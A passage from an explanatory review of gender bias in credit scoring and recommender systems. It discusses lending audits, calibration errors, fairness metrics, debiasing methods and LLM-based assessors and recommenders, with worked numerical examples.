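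Random forest's AUC of 0.98 probably overstates how well it would perform on new applicants. One input records whether a loan was restructured, and some of its categories apply only to loans that are already non-performing, which is the outcome the model is supposed to predict. A lender wouldn't have that information when deciding on an application. The fairness results cover only the models that include gender, so they can't show how removing it would affect women. Removing it left accuracy almost unchanged for three of the four models, but the car loan results showed that approvals can shift even when accuracy doesn't.

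### A credit assessor built on language models

A language model can assess an application without training on past loans, so a male majority in a lender's records can't directly cause any bias. But the model may have learned associations between gender and money from its training text. In *MASCA*, Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues (2025) built a credit assessor in which several language models, each with its own role, examine an application and pass on their findings. The best version used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, both now old.

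A test reported in July 2025 used 115 applications from the German dataset. Changing the applicant's gender from male to female, and nothing else, changed 14 of the outcomes (12%).

| Version of the application | Correct decisions out of 115 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 75 | 65.2% |
| Female | 67 | 58.3% |
| Gender removed | 59 | 51.3% |

A changed outcome can be either an approval or a refusal. Because there are only two possible decisions, each change makes a right decision wrong or a wrong one right. The total number of correct decisions fell by eight, so 11 of the 14 changed decisions became wrong and 3 became right. Some of the 11 could be good applicants who lost a loan because they were listed as female, and others could be risky applicants who gained one. Jajoo and colleagues don't report how many changes were approvals or refusals, but they do report that the assessor was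 less confident when it approved women.

The sample is also small. If switching gender had no systematic effect on accuracy, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still happen about 6% of the time. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some of the 14 outcomes might have changed if the researchers had rerun the male applications without switching gender.

Removing gender made the assessor's decisions about as accurate as a coin toss. Jajoo and colleagues take this as a sign of indirect bias from correlated variables, but lower accuracy alone doesn't show that women fared worse than men. The German dataset stores gender and marital status in a single field, so removing gender may have removed marital status too. In the full dataset, 70% of borrowers repaid, so if these 115 applicants were typical, approving everyone would have been more accurate than the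 assessor was with any version of the application.

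## Why women's risk of default can be overestimated

A gender-blind model can overestimate women's risk even if every record it learns from is correct. Suppose that among applicants with identical files, 10% of women and 14% of men default. The model assigns each of them the average default rate of past borrowers with the same file. If 70% of those borrowers were men, the average is 0.7 × 14% + 0.3 × 10% = 12.8%, which is 2.8 percentage points too high for women and 1.2 points too low for men.

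More generally, if men are a share w of the borrowers and default d points more often than women, the estimate is wd too high for women and (1 − w)d too low for men. With d = 4 points:

| Men's share of past borrowers | Predicted risk | Too high for women by | Too low for men by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.2% | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 12.0% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 70% | 12.8% | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
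| 90% | 13.6% | 3.6 points | 0.4 points |

Having mostly men in the data increases the overestimate of women's risk, but balancing the data doesn't eliminate it. When 70% of past borrowers are men, the estimate of women's risk is 2.8 points too high. With equal numbers of men and women, it would still be 2 points too high, so the imbalance adds only 0.8 points. Even if nearly all past borrowers were men, the imbalance would account for no more than half of the error.

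How much a lender overestimates a woman's risk of default depends on men's share of the borrowers whose credit files match hers, not their share of all its customers. Even if most of a lender's customers are men, most of the primary-school teachers it lends to might be women, and its estimate for teachers would then be closer to women's true risk.

The error also affects prices. With the break-even formula from earlier, p/(1 − p), the lender would charge everyone 14.7%. Prices based on each group's own risk would be 11.1% for women and 16.3% for men. The lender makes about £32 on every £1,000 it lends to women and loses about £14 on every £1,000 it lends to men. Because there are more men, the total gains and losses cancel out, so the lender can't tell from its overall accounts that its prices are wrong.

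A credit model can overestimate women's risk of default only if women and men with the same file default at different rates and no permitted variable captures the difference. If men default more because more of them have debts the lender doesn't know about, asking every applicant about other debts would correct the estimates without using gender. A proxy such as occupation would correct only part of the error.

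A permitted variable can also mean different things for women and men. *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024) gives the example of land, houses and cars, which in many places are less likely to be in a woman's name, even if she can rely on her family's property. Formal ownership may then be a good sign of a man's ability to repay but a poor sign of a woman's.

The same problem occurs in criminal justice. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that gender-blind tools that predict whether someone will commit another crime tend to overestimate the risk for women, and that adding gender to such a model can typically correct this.

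### Why default rates can mislead

One test of whether lenders hold women to a higher standard is whether female borrowers default less often than male borrowers. Caire and Fernandez Vidal, who wrote their guide for the financial-inclusion organisation CGAP, have worked with more than a hundred lenders in developing markets and came across very few where men repaid on time more often than women. They conclude that lenders hold women to a higher standard but, as with Chile's repayment rates, another possible explanation is that women are safer borrowers.

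Imagine a lender that knows everyone's exact risk and approves anyone below 10%:

| True risk | Women | Men | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 20 | Approve |
| 8% | 30 | 60 | Approve |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | Refuse |

Of the women who get loans, 4.0% default, compared with 6.5% of the men. The lender uses the same cut-off for both and makes no errors, but the rates differ because more of the women have a risk of default far below the cut-off. Coots and colleagues discuss this as the problem of inframarginality, meaning that an average over all borrowers is a poor guide to the standard applied to those at the margin.

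Profit is a better test of whether a lender overestimates women's risk, following an idea of the economist Gary Becker. A lender that prices loans by risk charges borrowers with an 8% chance of default more than those with a 2% chance, and expects the same return from both. If it consistently earns more on loans to women than on loans to men, it has probably charged women more than their risk warranted.

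### Profits on 79,251 American loans

Coots and colleagues applied the profit test to a large, unnamed US online lending platform. Software made all its approval and pricing decisions. The main dataset covers 79,251 unsecured three-year personal loans from 2019 and includes monthly repayments and every variable the platform used to estimate risk.

They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the money lent. For example, lending $1,000 and getting back $1,083 a year later is a return of 8.3%. They combined the cash flows from all of each group's loans and calculated a single return for the group.

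| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 31,383 | 34,375 |
| Average loan | $9,418 | $9,077 |
| Average annual percentage rate (APR) | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Share who defaulted | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Platform's annual return | 9.1% | 8.3% |

Men defaulted about 12% more often than women but paid almost the same interest rate. If the platform had charged the average woman 0.8 percentage points less, enough to roughly match its return on men, she would have saved about $140 over three years.

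Loans to men were also less profitable than loans to women within each racial group, so differences in race don't explain the gender gap. The platform earned less on loans to Black borrowers (7.7%) than on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers (between 8.3% and 8.8%), which suggests that Black borrowers got relatively favourable prices.

### Could caution or shopping around explain the gap?

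Equal returns are the right benchmark only if the lender doesn't mind risk. A cautious lender wants a higher return on risky loans, so it might accept a lower return from men if they were safer. This platform did set higher targets for riskier loans. It measured risk by the share of the loan it expected to lose:

(1/P₀) · Σ f(t) · (Pₜ − Rₜ)

Here P₀ is the original loan, f(t) is the probability of default in month t, Pₜ is the amount still owed then, and Rₜ is the amount the lender expects to recover. For example, a $1,000 loan might have a 5% chance of default when $800 is still owed and a 5% chance when $400 is owed. If the lender recovers nothing, it expects to lose $40 + $20 = $60, or 6% of the loan.

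The platform lost a larger share of the money it lent to men than of the money it lent to women, and its target returns were higher for men on average. This caution should have made loans to men slightly more profitable.

Men may also shop around more and accept only good offers, which would lower the lender's return on the men who accept its loans. Coots and colleagues used a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what would happen if all approved applicants accepted the loan they first requested. They fitted an equation that predicts a loan's return from the borrower's risk, loan size and interest rate, then applied it to these applicants. Men's loans were still predicted to be less profitable than women's.

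This check is weaker than the one for caution because only about 15% of approved applicants accepted an offer. Most of the predicted returns are therefore for people who never took a loan, but the equation is based on data from people who did, and they may behave differently.

### Rebuilding the risk model

The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same variables, without gender or race. Its predictions matched the observed default rates for men but were slightly too high for women. A second version that included estimates of gender and race was well calibrated for both men and women.

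The two versions ranked borrowers by risk almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.665 without gender and race and 0.667 with them. Leaving out gender also hardly affected overall accuracy for the European car loans.

The researchers also found that, among borrowers the platform charged the same interest rate, women defaulted slightly less often than men. They take this as a sign that the platform's own model has the same flaw as their substitute. But the same gap would appear if the platform estimated women's risk correctly and charged more to kinds of borrower who would accept higher rates, and who were more often women. The substitute model is therefore better evidence that the risk estimates are wrong, though the platform's model may differ from it.

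The researchers then simulated a switch to the version with gender and race:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Change in average interest rate | About zero | +0.3 points |

Women's average rate would stay the same under the new model even if the old one overcharged them, possibly because the newly approved women are riskier than those who already qualified. If 100 women's rates fell from 20.0% to 19.8% and two more women got loans at 30%, the average would still be 20.0%. The new model also added race, which may explain some of the changes for women and men. Using such a model would be illegal under current US lending law, and the researchers include the simulation only as an illustration.

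### How much of this error comes from a male majority?

The male majority would explain very little of any overestimate, because men were only 52% of the borrowers whose gender the platform could estimate. If the default rates of women and men with identical files differed by 1.3 percentage points, the same as the overall difference, the formula at the start of this section would put women's risk 0.68 points too high. With equal numbers of women and men, it would still be 0.65 points too high.

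The formula also predicts that men's risk would be underestimated by about 0.6 points, but the substitute model was well calibrated for men. The borrowers of unknown gender may be part of the reason. They defaulted most often (12.3%), which would have raised everyone's estimates.

Coots and colleagues can't identify what the model is missing. They suggest that some groups may have more help from friends and family when money is short, which application forms don't record, but stress that this is only one of many possible explanations.

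The audit is also limited to one lender, and others may have different customers and models. US lenders generally can't ask about gender except for mortgages, so the platform guessed it from first names and couldn't do so for 17% of borrowers. Wrong guesses tend to make a gap look smaller. With equal numbers in each group, if 10% of the women and 10% of the men were misclassified, a true gap of 1 point would look like 0.8. The profit test also covers only prices. If the platform had turned away creditworthy women at random and priced the remaining loans fairly, the test would not have detected it.

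### Lithuanian loans and American mortgages

*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) describes a similar pattern on a Lithuanian peer-to-peer platform, where individuals lend to each other. Among 9,707 loans, men's odds of default were 37% higher than those of women with the same credit rating, age, education and loan size. Men and women paid about the same interest rate. Women were older on average (40 against 35), but age didn't explain the difference in defaults. Women also earned less than men, yet defaulted less often in every income group.

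The researchers didn't estimate how far the platform misjudged each group's risk, but the overall default rate (7.9%) and men's share of the loans (55%) allow a rough calculation. If the 37% difference applied to a typical borrower, about 6.7% of women and 8.9% of men would default. Predicting a 7.9% risk for everyone would then overestimate women's risk by 1.2 percentage points and underestimate men's by 1.0. If women and men had equal shares of the loans, the overestimate for women would still be 1.1 points.

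The statistical model left out household composition and the details of the platform's own scoring. But women also defaulted less often at almost every interest rate, which supports the idea that the platform's prices did not reflect a real difference in risk.

The difference appears to be much smaller for American mortgages. The Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, compared about 17 million men and 13 million women who had borrowed without a partner of the other sex. If a man had a 6% risk of default, a woman with the same characteristics had a 5.8% risk. A model that assigned both the average risk would overestimate the woman's by only about 0.1 percentage points.

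Matthews (2016) reports in *Study Finds Women Are Charged Higher Rates for Mortgages* that, according to the institute, women pay higher prices because lenders base prices on credit characteristics, and women with weaker characteristics repay better than those characteristics suggest. Jun Zhu, one of the study's authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that it was not known why women repay better.

Higher prices for women don't necessarily mean that lenders overestimated their risk. *Women are Left Behind* (Tsouderou and Tüzel, 2024) compared single women and single men who took out mortgages in 2018 and 2019. In the same neighbourhood and period, women paid interest rates about 0.03 percentage points higher, or roughly $70 more a year on the average loan of $231,000. Their upfront costs were also higher by 0.16% of the loan, or about $370.

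Survey data in the same study show that single women considered fewer lenders and loans and were less likely to check whether an offer was reasonable. The gaps were larger in richer areas and in places where boys did better than girls at maths, though Tsouderou and Tüzel don't claim that differences in maths skills cause the price gap. Their results show why a higher interest rate is weak evidence of a faulty risk model unless researchers also check default rates.

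### Lower scores for subprime borrowers

Lenders often rely on credit scores from outside companies, and these scores can have the same problem as the lenders' own models. Liu and Liang (2025) looked for this problem among subprime borrowers, whose weak credit records make it hard to borrow on normal terms. Their university's business school describes the results in Bennett's *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (2025).

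Liu and Liang found that women's credit scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than men's after accounting for payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history and other risk variables. Yet women defaulted as often as men with the same score, or less often. Liu and Liang conclude that the scores penalise creditworthy women, and Liu says that even a gap of this size can mean higher interest rates and lower credit limits.

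US credit scoring software calculates scores from the credit record and doesn't use gender. If the researchers had accounted for everything in the record exactly as the software does, they would have found no gap between women's and men's scores. The remaining gap of 6 to 8 points must therefore come from parts of the record that their variables miss or simplify, such as how recently someone missed a payment. Those parts might predict default well or poorly.

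*Gender-Related Differences in Credit Use and Credit Scores* (2018), a Federal Reserve study by the economist Geng Li, shows how much the choice of controls matters. It compares 3,931 single women with 3,776 single men, all aged 21 to 40, using credit scores that run from 501 to 990.

| Differences accounted for | Women's score compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Year only | −17.7 points |
| Year, age, education, race and income | −10.8 points |
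| Year and credit history | −0.1 points |

Credit history explains essentially the whole gap. Single women used more of their credit limits than single men and had missed payments more often. Among those in their thirties, 33.9% of women and 29.8% of men had been behind on a payment at some point.

This shows that the scores follow the credit record, as they are designed to, but not that they are fair to women. Suppose some women missed payments during a divorce and have been reliable since, while men with the same record are still struggling. The record would fully explain the women's lower scores, but the scores would still overestimate their risk. Li didn't test whether women and men with the same score defaulted equally often.

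Liu and Liang's comparison of default rates at the same score is therefore stronger evidence than the 6 to 8 points. Bennett doesn't report how large the difference in default was, and "equal or lower" means women's risk was not overestimated in every comparison. The results may also not apply to people with good credit.

### A biased score or a noisy one?

Women can default less often than men with the same score even if the score isn't biased against them. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) makes this point about groups in general. Its simulations show that random error alone can produce this pattern if the groups' underlying risks differ.

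Suppose credit scores contain random error, so the best estimate of a person's true default risk is 80% of the risk their score indicates plus 20% of their group's average. Women's average risk is 10% and men's is 14%. Among people whose score indicates a 20% risk, women's true risk is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18.0%, and men's is 18.8%. Lenders that charge everyone with the same score the same rate will therefore charge women too much relative to men, even though the score contains no penalty for women.

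Liu and Liang also found that, for most types of loan, the scores were slightly better at predicting default among men, as measured by AUC, which fits this explanation. AUC depends only on how well a score ranks people within a group, so taking 7 points off every woman's score would leave it unchanged. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, bias likewise had little effect on differences in AUC. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that women's scores are too low, although Bennett presents it as further evidence of bias against women. A lower AUC for women suggests that their credit records are less informative, which could be because the records are thinner or because the scoring formula mainly fits men.

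### Do women have lower scores in general?

Published comparisons of women's and men's average credit scores conflict, and many come from companies that sell or promote scores. *Men vs. Women* (2016), by the credit bureau Experian, reported a slightly higher average for women. A month earlier, the credit service Credit Sesame had reported the opposite, according to Zarya's *Why Being a Woman Hurts Your Credit Score* (2016). Wise Bread's *Surprise! There's a Gender Gap in Mortgages, Too* gives the Urban Institute's figures for people with mortgages. The largest gap is in Credit Karma's British figures, cited in Which?'s *Women's lower credit scores mean they pay nearly £17,000 more to borrow* (2021).

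| Who supplied the figures | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experian, US | 675 | 670 | +5 |
| Credit Sesame, US | 621 | 630 | −9 |
| Urban Institute, US mortgages, 2004–2014 | 711 | 712 | −1 |
| Credit Karma, UK | 652 | 705 | −53 |

FICO, which created one of the best-known American credit scores, also says in *IWD 2022* (2022) that women's and men's average scores are "around the same". It gives no figures, and the statement appears in a promotional article for International Women's Day.

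Credit Sesame's averages are 40 to 54 points below Experian's, so the two companies probably looked at different people or used different scores. Credit Karma's British figures may not be comparable with these American ones, since British scores can use other scales. Credit Karma's estimate that lower scores cost a woman £16,913 over her lifetime doesn't show that women pay too much for their risk, because whether they do depends on how often they default.

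Comparing men's and women's average credit scores doesn't show whether the scores are accurate for women. In the Urban Institute's mortgage data, men and women had almost identical average scores, but women were slightly less likely to default than men with the same characteristics. In Experian's data, women had higher average scores, but they also had an 8.1% lower incidence of late mortgage payments, so their higher scores may have been accurate.

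Women are not always the safer borrowers. *Gender as a Risk Factor* cites a study of a Chinese lending platform that found no significant effect of gender on default. In the German data that Hurlin and colleagues used, women defaulted more often than men. A model that gave everyone in that data the overall default rate of 30% would underestimate women's risk by 5.2 percentage points and overestimate men's by 2.3. The male majority would then benefit women by pulling their estimated risk down towards men's lower rate.

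The error would probably be smaller in practice. The German women were younger than the men, had been in their jobs for less time and were less likely to own a home. A gender-blind model can use all of those facts, so it could account for some of the difference in default.

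## Correcting recommender systems

Researchers have tried to close gaps between women and men by changing a recommender's training data, changing what the model minimises during training, or rearranging each list of recommendations after the model has produced it.

A correction can close the accuracy gap between men and women by making men's recommendations worse, which helps nobody. Women get more accurate recommendations only if their own accuracy score rises.

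### Changing the data

Copying women's records did little to improve accuracy in the LFM-2b experiments. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, adding invented users to the training data. A developer chooses the invented users' ratings so that the model's errors for real users become more equal across groups. For example, invented users who like both a little-known film and films that many women like could raise the ratings the model predicts those women would give the little-known one.

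### A penalty for unequal errors

Yao and Huang (2017), in *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences*, change the training formula instead. Their version of matrix factorisation minimises

J + αU

where J is the usual prediction error plus the penalty on large numbers, U is a measure of unfairness, and α sets how much U counts. They propose four measures. The one they call value unfairness is

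U = (1/n) Σⱼ |(women's average prediction − women's average rating) − (men's average prediction − men's average rating)|

with the averages taken separately for each of the n items. Here are two films, each rated by two women and two men:

| | Women's ratings | Predictions for women | Average error | Men's ratings | Predictions for men | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 5, 4 | 4.0, 3.6 | −0.7 | 3, 2 | 3.0, 2.2 | +0.1 |
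| Film B | 2, 3 | 2.8, 3.2 | +0.5 | 4, 5 | 4.2, 4.6 | −0.1 |

The errors differ by 0.8 stars for film A and 0.6 for film B, so U is 0.7. With α = 0.5, the penalty adds 0.35 to the total that training minimises.

An older kind of penalty enforces parity, which requires the average prediction to be the same for women and men. In this example, predictions average 3.4 stars for women and 3.5 for men, so parity almost holds even though the model has misjudged women's opinion of both films. Yao and Huang argue that parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to gender. Researchers still use their alternative, value unfairness, and *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) bases its own measure on it.

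Value unfairness has weaknesses too. It would drop to zero if the predictions for men became as wrong as those for women, although the error term J discourages this. It also averages errors over each group, so a prediction one star too high for one woman cancels out one that is a star too low for another.

Yao and Huang first tested the penalty on 400 simulated students choosing among 300 courses. Half the students were women, but only a fifth of the women liked science and technology courses, compared with four-fifths of the men. The penalty cut value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.245 and overall prediction error from 0.317 to 0.130.

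The effect on real film ratings was much smaller. For 2,953 MovieLens users, value unfairness fell from 0.234 to 0.223, and the prediction error hardly changed (0.887 to 0.886). The simulated data had a severe imbalance built in, so the penalty probably had more unfairness to correct.

### Training a model to hide gender

Adversarial training tries to remove gender from the list of numbers that a recommender learns for each user. It works like this:

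1. The recommender learns each user's numbers in the usual way.
2. A second model, the adversary, learns to guess users' gender from those numbers.
3. The recommender changes the numbers to make the adversary's guesses worse while keeping its own predictions accurate.
4. The adversary learns from the new numbers, and the cycle repeats.

In a simple version, training minimises the recommender's error minus β times the error of an adversary that predicts gender. Suppose β is 0.5. If one set of parameters gives errors of 0.80 for the recommender and 0.30 for the adversary, the total is 0.65. If another set gives errors of 0.82 and 0.60, the total is 0.52. Training would favour the second set, which makes the recommender slightly less accurate but hides gender better.

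*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) applied this method to MovieLens 1M, after confirming that the uncorrected user numbers reveal gender. The researchers also tested the corrected numbers with several other kinds of classifier. This matters because a recommender can learn to hide gender from one adversary while leaving patterns that a different one would detect.

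*Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a design that gives each user two lists of numbers, one for information about gender and one for everything else, and uses an adversary to keep gender out of the second list. Liu, Wu and Zhu (2025), in *Alleviating User-Sensitive Bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model*, instead penalise any similarity between a user's learned interests and a set of numbers that represents traits such as gender. They report improvements in both accuracy and fairness on three datasets.

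Hiding gender doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. A recommender that represented every user with the same numbers would hide gender perfectly, but those numbers would contain no information about anyone's taste.

### Rearranging the finished list

Re-ranking leaves the trained model as it is. In one version that Boratto and colleagues tested, software starts with a long list of recommendations for each user and picks the final items from it. It tries to keep overall accuracy as high as possible while limiting the difference between two groups of users. (Moving male artists down a list, as in the feedback-loop simulations, is also re-ranking, but it is meant to help artists and not listeners.)

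Re-ranking can make men's lists worse more easily than it can make women's lists better. The model has already put each woman's list in the order it estimates is best, so reordering helps her only if those estimates are wrong in a way the re-ranking can detect. Moving a man's best recommendations down his list, however, will nearly always make it worse.

A related method corrects the predicted ratings. If women in the training data rated films 0.3 stars higher than the model predicted, the software adds 0.3 to the predictions for women. The predictions become more accurate on average, but adding the same amount to every film's predicted rating doesn't change how the films are ranked.

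### Eight methods tested under the same conditions

Most papers that propose a correction compare it only with doing nothing. Boratto and colleagues found 15 published methods for making recommendations fairer to users and tried to run them all under the same conditions. They succeeded with eight but couldn't get complete, working code for the other seven.

| Method | What it changes | How it works |
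|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Data | Balances women's and men's records by random sampling |
| Invented users | Data | Adds ratings that make errors more equal |
| Balanced neighbours | Training | Bases recommendations on equal numbers of women and men |
| Co-clustering | Training | Groups users and items so that preferences don't depend on gender |
| Independence penalty | Training | Penalises any link between predicted ratings and gender |
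| Adversarial filter | Training | Removes gender from learned numbers |
| Re-ranking | Finished list | Limits the accuracy gap when choosing the final items |
| Rating correction | Predicted ratings | Adds a group's average error to its predictions |

Each method was tested with the algorithms its inventors had used. The data came from MovieLens 1M and a Last.fm dataset with 268 listeners. Four of the methods work only on predicted ratings, three work only on ranked lists, and resampling works on both.

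The table below covers ranked lists. Boratto and colleagues published the overall NDCG and the gap between men's and women's scores. The separate MovieLens scores for men and women are calculated from those two figures and the proportion of users who are men (71.7%). The Last.fm columns give only the size of the gap.

| Method and algorithm | Men, MovieLens | Women, MovieLens | Gap, MovieLens | Gap, Last.fm |
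|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced neighbours, SLIM | 0.090 → 0.092 | 0.068 → 0.064 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.128 → 0.072 |
| Co-clustering | 0.046 → 0.022 | 0.040 → 0.018 | 0.006 → 0.004 | 0.035 → 0.058 |
| Re-ranking, BiasedMF | 0.117 → 0.116 | 0.101 → 0.103 | 0.016 → 0.013 | 0.076 → 0.049 |
| Re-ranking, NCF | 0.125 → 0.124 | 0.107 → 0.109 | 0.018 → 0.015 | 0.046 → 0.023 |
| Re-ranking, PMF | 0.129 → 0.127 | 0.109 → 0.112 | 0.020 → 0.015 | 0.069 → 0.049 |
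| Re-ranking, STAMP | 0.072 → 0.070 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 0.013 → 0.009 | 0.024 → 0.018 |
| Resampling, FunkSVD | 0.019 → 0.016 | 0.015 → 0.014 | 0.004 → 0.002 | 0.006 → 0.003 |
| Resampling, ItemKNN | 0.151 → 0.142 | 0.113 → 0.112 | 0.038 → 0.030 | 0.127 → 0.116 |
| Resampling, most popular | 0.120 → 0.112 | 0.085 → 0.082 | 0.035 → 0.030 | 0.085 → 0.102 |
| Resampling, UserKNN | 0.146 → 0.138 | 0.115 → 0.114 | 0.031 → 0.024 | 0.110 → 0.106 |

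On MovieLens, the gap narrowed in nine of the ten tests, but only re-ranking noticeably improved recommendations for women. It raised their scores by 2% or 3%, and even these gains are uncertain because the published figures are rounded. Resampling narrowed the gap by making recommendations worse for men, without improving them for women. Co-clustering roughly halved both groups' scores.

On Last.fm, all ten uncorrected algorithms were more accurate for the smaller gender group, and seven of these gaps were statistically significant. The smaller group was probably women, as in other Last.fm data. Users in the minority therefore don't always get worse recommendations, and closing the gap here could make recommendations less accurate for women. Seven of the ten combinations narrowed the gap on both datasets.

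The results for predicted ratings were less consistent. Of 13 combinations of method and algorithm, seven narrowed the gap in prediction error on MovieLens and four on Last.fm, but only three on both. The largest improvements were on Last.fm, where invented users cut the gap from 0.145 to 0.029 and the adversarial filter cut it from 0.151 to 0.038. But the uncorrected algorithms in those two tests had much larger errors than the others, so the methods may mainly have repaired a poor fit. On MovieLens, invented users left the gap unchanged at 0.034, and the adversarial filter reduced it only from 0.038 to 0.034.

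Boratto and colleagues also measured independence, meaning how similar the predicted scores are for women and men. They measured it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of scores below any given value. If 45% of women's predicted ratings and 40% of men's are below 3.5 stars, and no other value gives a larger difference, the statistic is 0.05.

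A method can improve independence while making the accuracy gap worse. On MovieLens, two versions of the independence penalty reduced the statistic from 0.056 to 0.032 but increased the gap in prediction error from 0.029 to 0.046, to women's disadvantage. One would expect this from Yao and Huang's objection to parity. Both measures improved on both datasets in only four of the 23 tests, all of which used re-ranking. Boratto and colleagues don't name a best method, because many of the methods can't easily be adapted to other algorithms for a direct comparison.

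### Should a model of taste ignore gender?

Suppose the first of a user's two numbers measures a liking for romances. Women average (0.6, 0.2) and men average (−0.2, 0.2), so only the first number differs by gender. One woman's numbers are (0.9, 0.5). There are at least two ways to remove gender from them:

- **Projection** removes the whole dimension on which women and men differ. Her numbers become (0, 0.5), and the model no longer knows that she loves romances. A man who loves them loses that information too.
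- **Subtraction** takes away the average for her gender, leaving (0.3, 0.3). The model still knows that she likes romances more than most women do, but a woman with exactly average tastes would be left with (0, 0).

*The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* (Krause, Göritz and Gratz, 2025) proposes a third method, gender deconfounding. During training, each item gets one adjustment for women and another for men, meant to capture how gender affects its appeal. The developers then drop both adjustments when they produce recommendations, but keep the numbers specific to each user. The method therefore requires data on users' gender during training.

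They compared the three methods on people's choices of adult-education courses:

| Method | Average difference in a course's rank between women and men | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.80 places | 0.73 |
| Projection | 2.24 places | 0.72 |
| Subtraction | 1.82 places | 0.72 |
| Gender deconfounding | 1.43 places | 0.73 |

Krause and colleagues measured ranks because a parity measure based on predicted scores can improve without any change to the recommendations. For example, halving every predicted score halves the difference between women's and men's scores but leaves every recommendation list in the same order.

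The case for erasing gender depends on what the system recommends. If a woman has watched fifty romances, her history is good evidence of her taste, and erasing that evidence would make her recommendations worse for little benefit. Her past choices of jobs and courses, however, may partly reflect what other people expected of her or what earlier systems showed her. A reasonable compromise is to use her own choices while limiting what the model assumes about her from other women's choices. Of the three methods, gender deconfounding comes closest to this.

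### What users thought of the corrected recommendations

In an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, about 200 college students preferred uncorrected recommendations of what to study. Krause and colleagues thought the comparison was flawed, partly because the two recommenders differed in more than the gender correction. They ran a larger experiment with 800 German speakers and analysed answers from 378 women and 384 men.

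The recommender had been trained on data from 284 other people, 74% of them women. When a vegan baking course was on offer, women had chosen it 38% of the time and men 9%. Each new participant made ten choices, each among four courses, and then got recommendations from a separate set of 50. Half the participants, chosen at random, got recommendations corrected by gender deconfounding.

Women rated the uncorrected recommendations significantly higher than the corrected ones, while men showed no significant preference. The published statistics imply that the correction lowered women's satisfaction by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale and left men's almost unchanged. Half the participants also read a short explanation of gender bias and were told that the system had removed gender stereotypes, whether or not it had. The explanation did not significantly change the ratings.

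Women may have preferred the uncorrected version because they made up 74% of the training data. Suppose women would rate a course 6 out of 7 and men would rate it 2. A model that fits the average of the training data would predict 0.74 × 6 + 0.26 × 2 = 4.96, which is 1.04 too low for women and 2.96 too high for men. A correction that gives both genders equal weight would predict 4, which is 2 points off for each. The correction would therefore increase the error for women by 0.96 and reduce it for men by the same amount. Men's ratings barely changed in the experiment, so women's majority is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

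Krause and colleagues can't separate the effect of being a woman from the effect of being in the majority. They suggest training one model mostly on women's choices and another mostly on men's, then comparing how users react. Participants also rated courses they didn't have to take or pay for, so people making real decisions might respond differently.

### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can suggest items based on a list of what someone has watched or clicked on. It may respond to the user's gender if the prompt states or hints at it, for example with the word "her". *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that bias can come from the model's original training text as well as from a service's own records. Balancing the records of women and men would not remove associations that the model learned from that text.

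The easiest correction is to add an instruction to be fair to the model's prompt. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested this in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* with three small models released in 2023 and 2024. They used 300 users from a job dataset and 300 from a news dataset, and prompted the models for five recommendations for "this user", then for "her", "him" and "them".

The fairness measure compares how much each gendered list overlaps with the neutral one. If the overlap is 0.50 for "him", 0.45 for "them" and 0.40 for "her", the spread between the highest and lowest is 0.10, and a lower spread counts as fairer. Of the three fairness prompts, one told the model that it was an unbiased recommender, one gave a general instruction to avoid bias, and one mentioned gender specifically.

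| Spread in overlap | No fairness prompt | Unbiased role | General instruction | Instruction naming gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, Gemma 2 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Jobs, Llama 3.1 | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Jobs, Mistral | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| News, Gemma 2 | 0.223 | 0.265 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| News, Llama 3.1 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| News, Mistral | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.083 |

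The largest fairness improvement that Rotar and colleagues report from fairness prompts, 74%, was for age. For gender, the prompts worsened the spread in seven of nine comparisons on jobs, while on news they improved it in five, worsened it in three and left it unchanged in one.

The spread can also miss large differences. If the lists for "her" and "him" each share three titles with the neutral list, the spread between them is zero, even if the three titles are different for each list. A fairness prompt can also draw attention to gender. When the prompt named gender and referred to the user as "her", the models recommended more news about women's achievements and women's sport, while the lists for "him" and "them" changed little.

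*Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates how much each training record contributes to the gender gap and selects a small set of harmful records. The method then adjusts the model in one step to approximate the result of training without them.

In a test on MovieLens 1M with a version of Llama 3.1, the correction reduced the gap in hit rate (how often the top 20 included the film a user chose next) from 0.0093 to 0.0058 when the prompts didn't mention gender. The correction took 1.5 hours, on top of the roughly 35 hours needed to train the recommender. An adversarial method took 59 hours and widened the gap to 0.0124.

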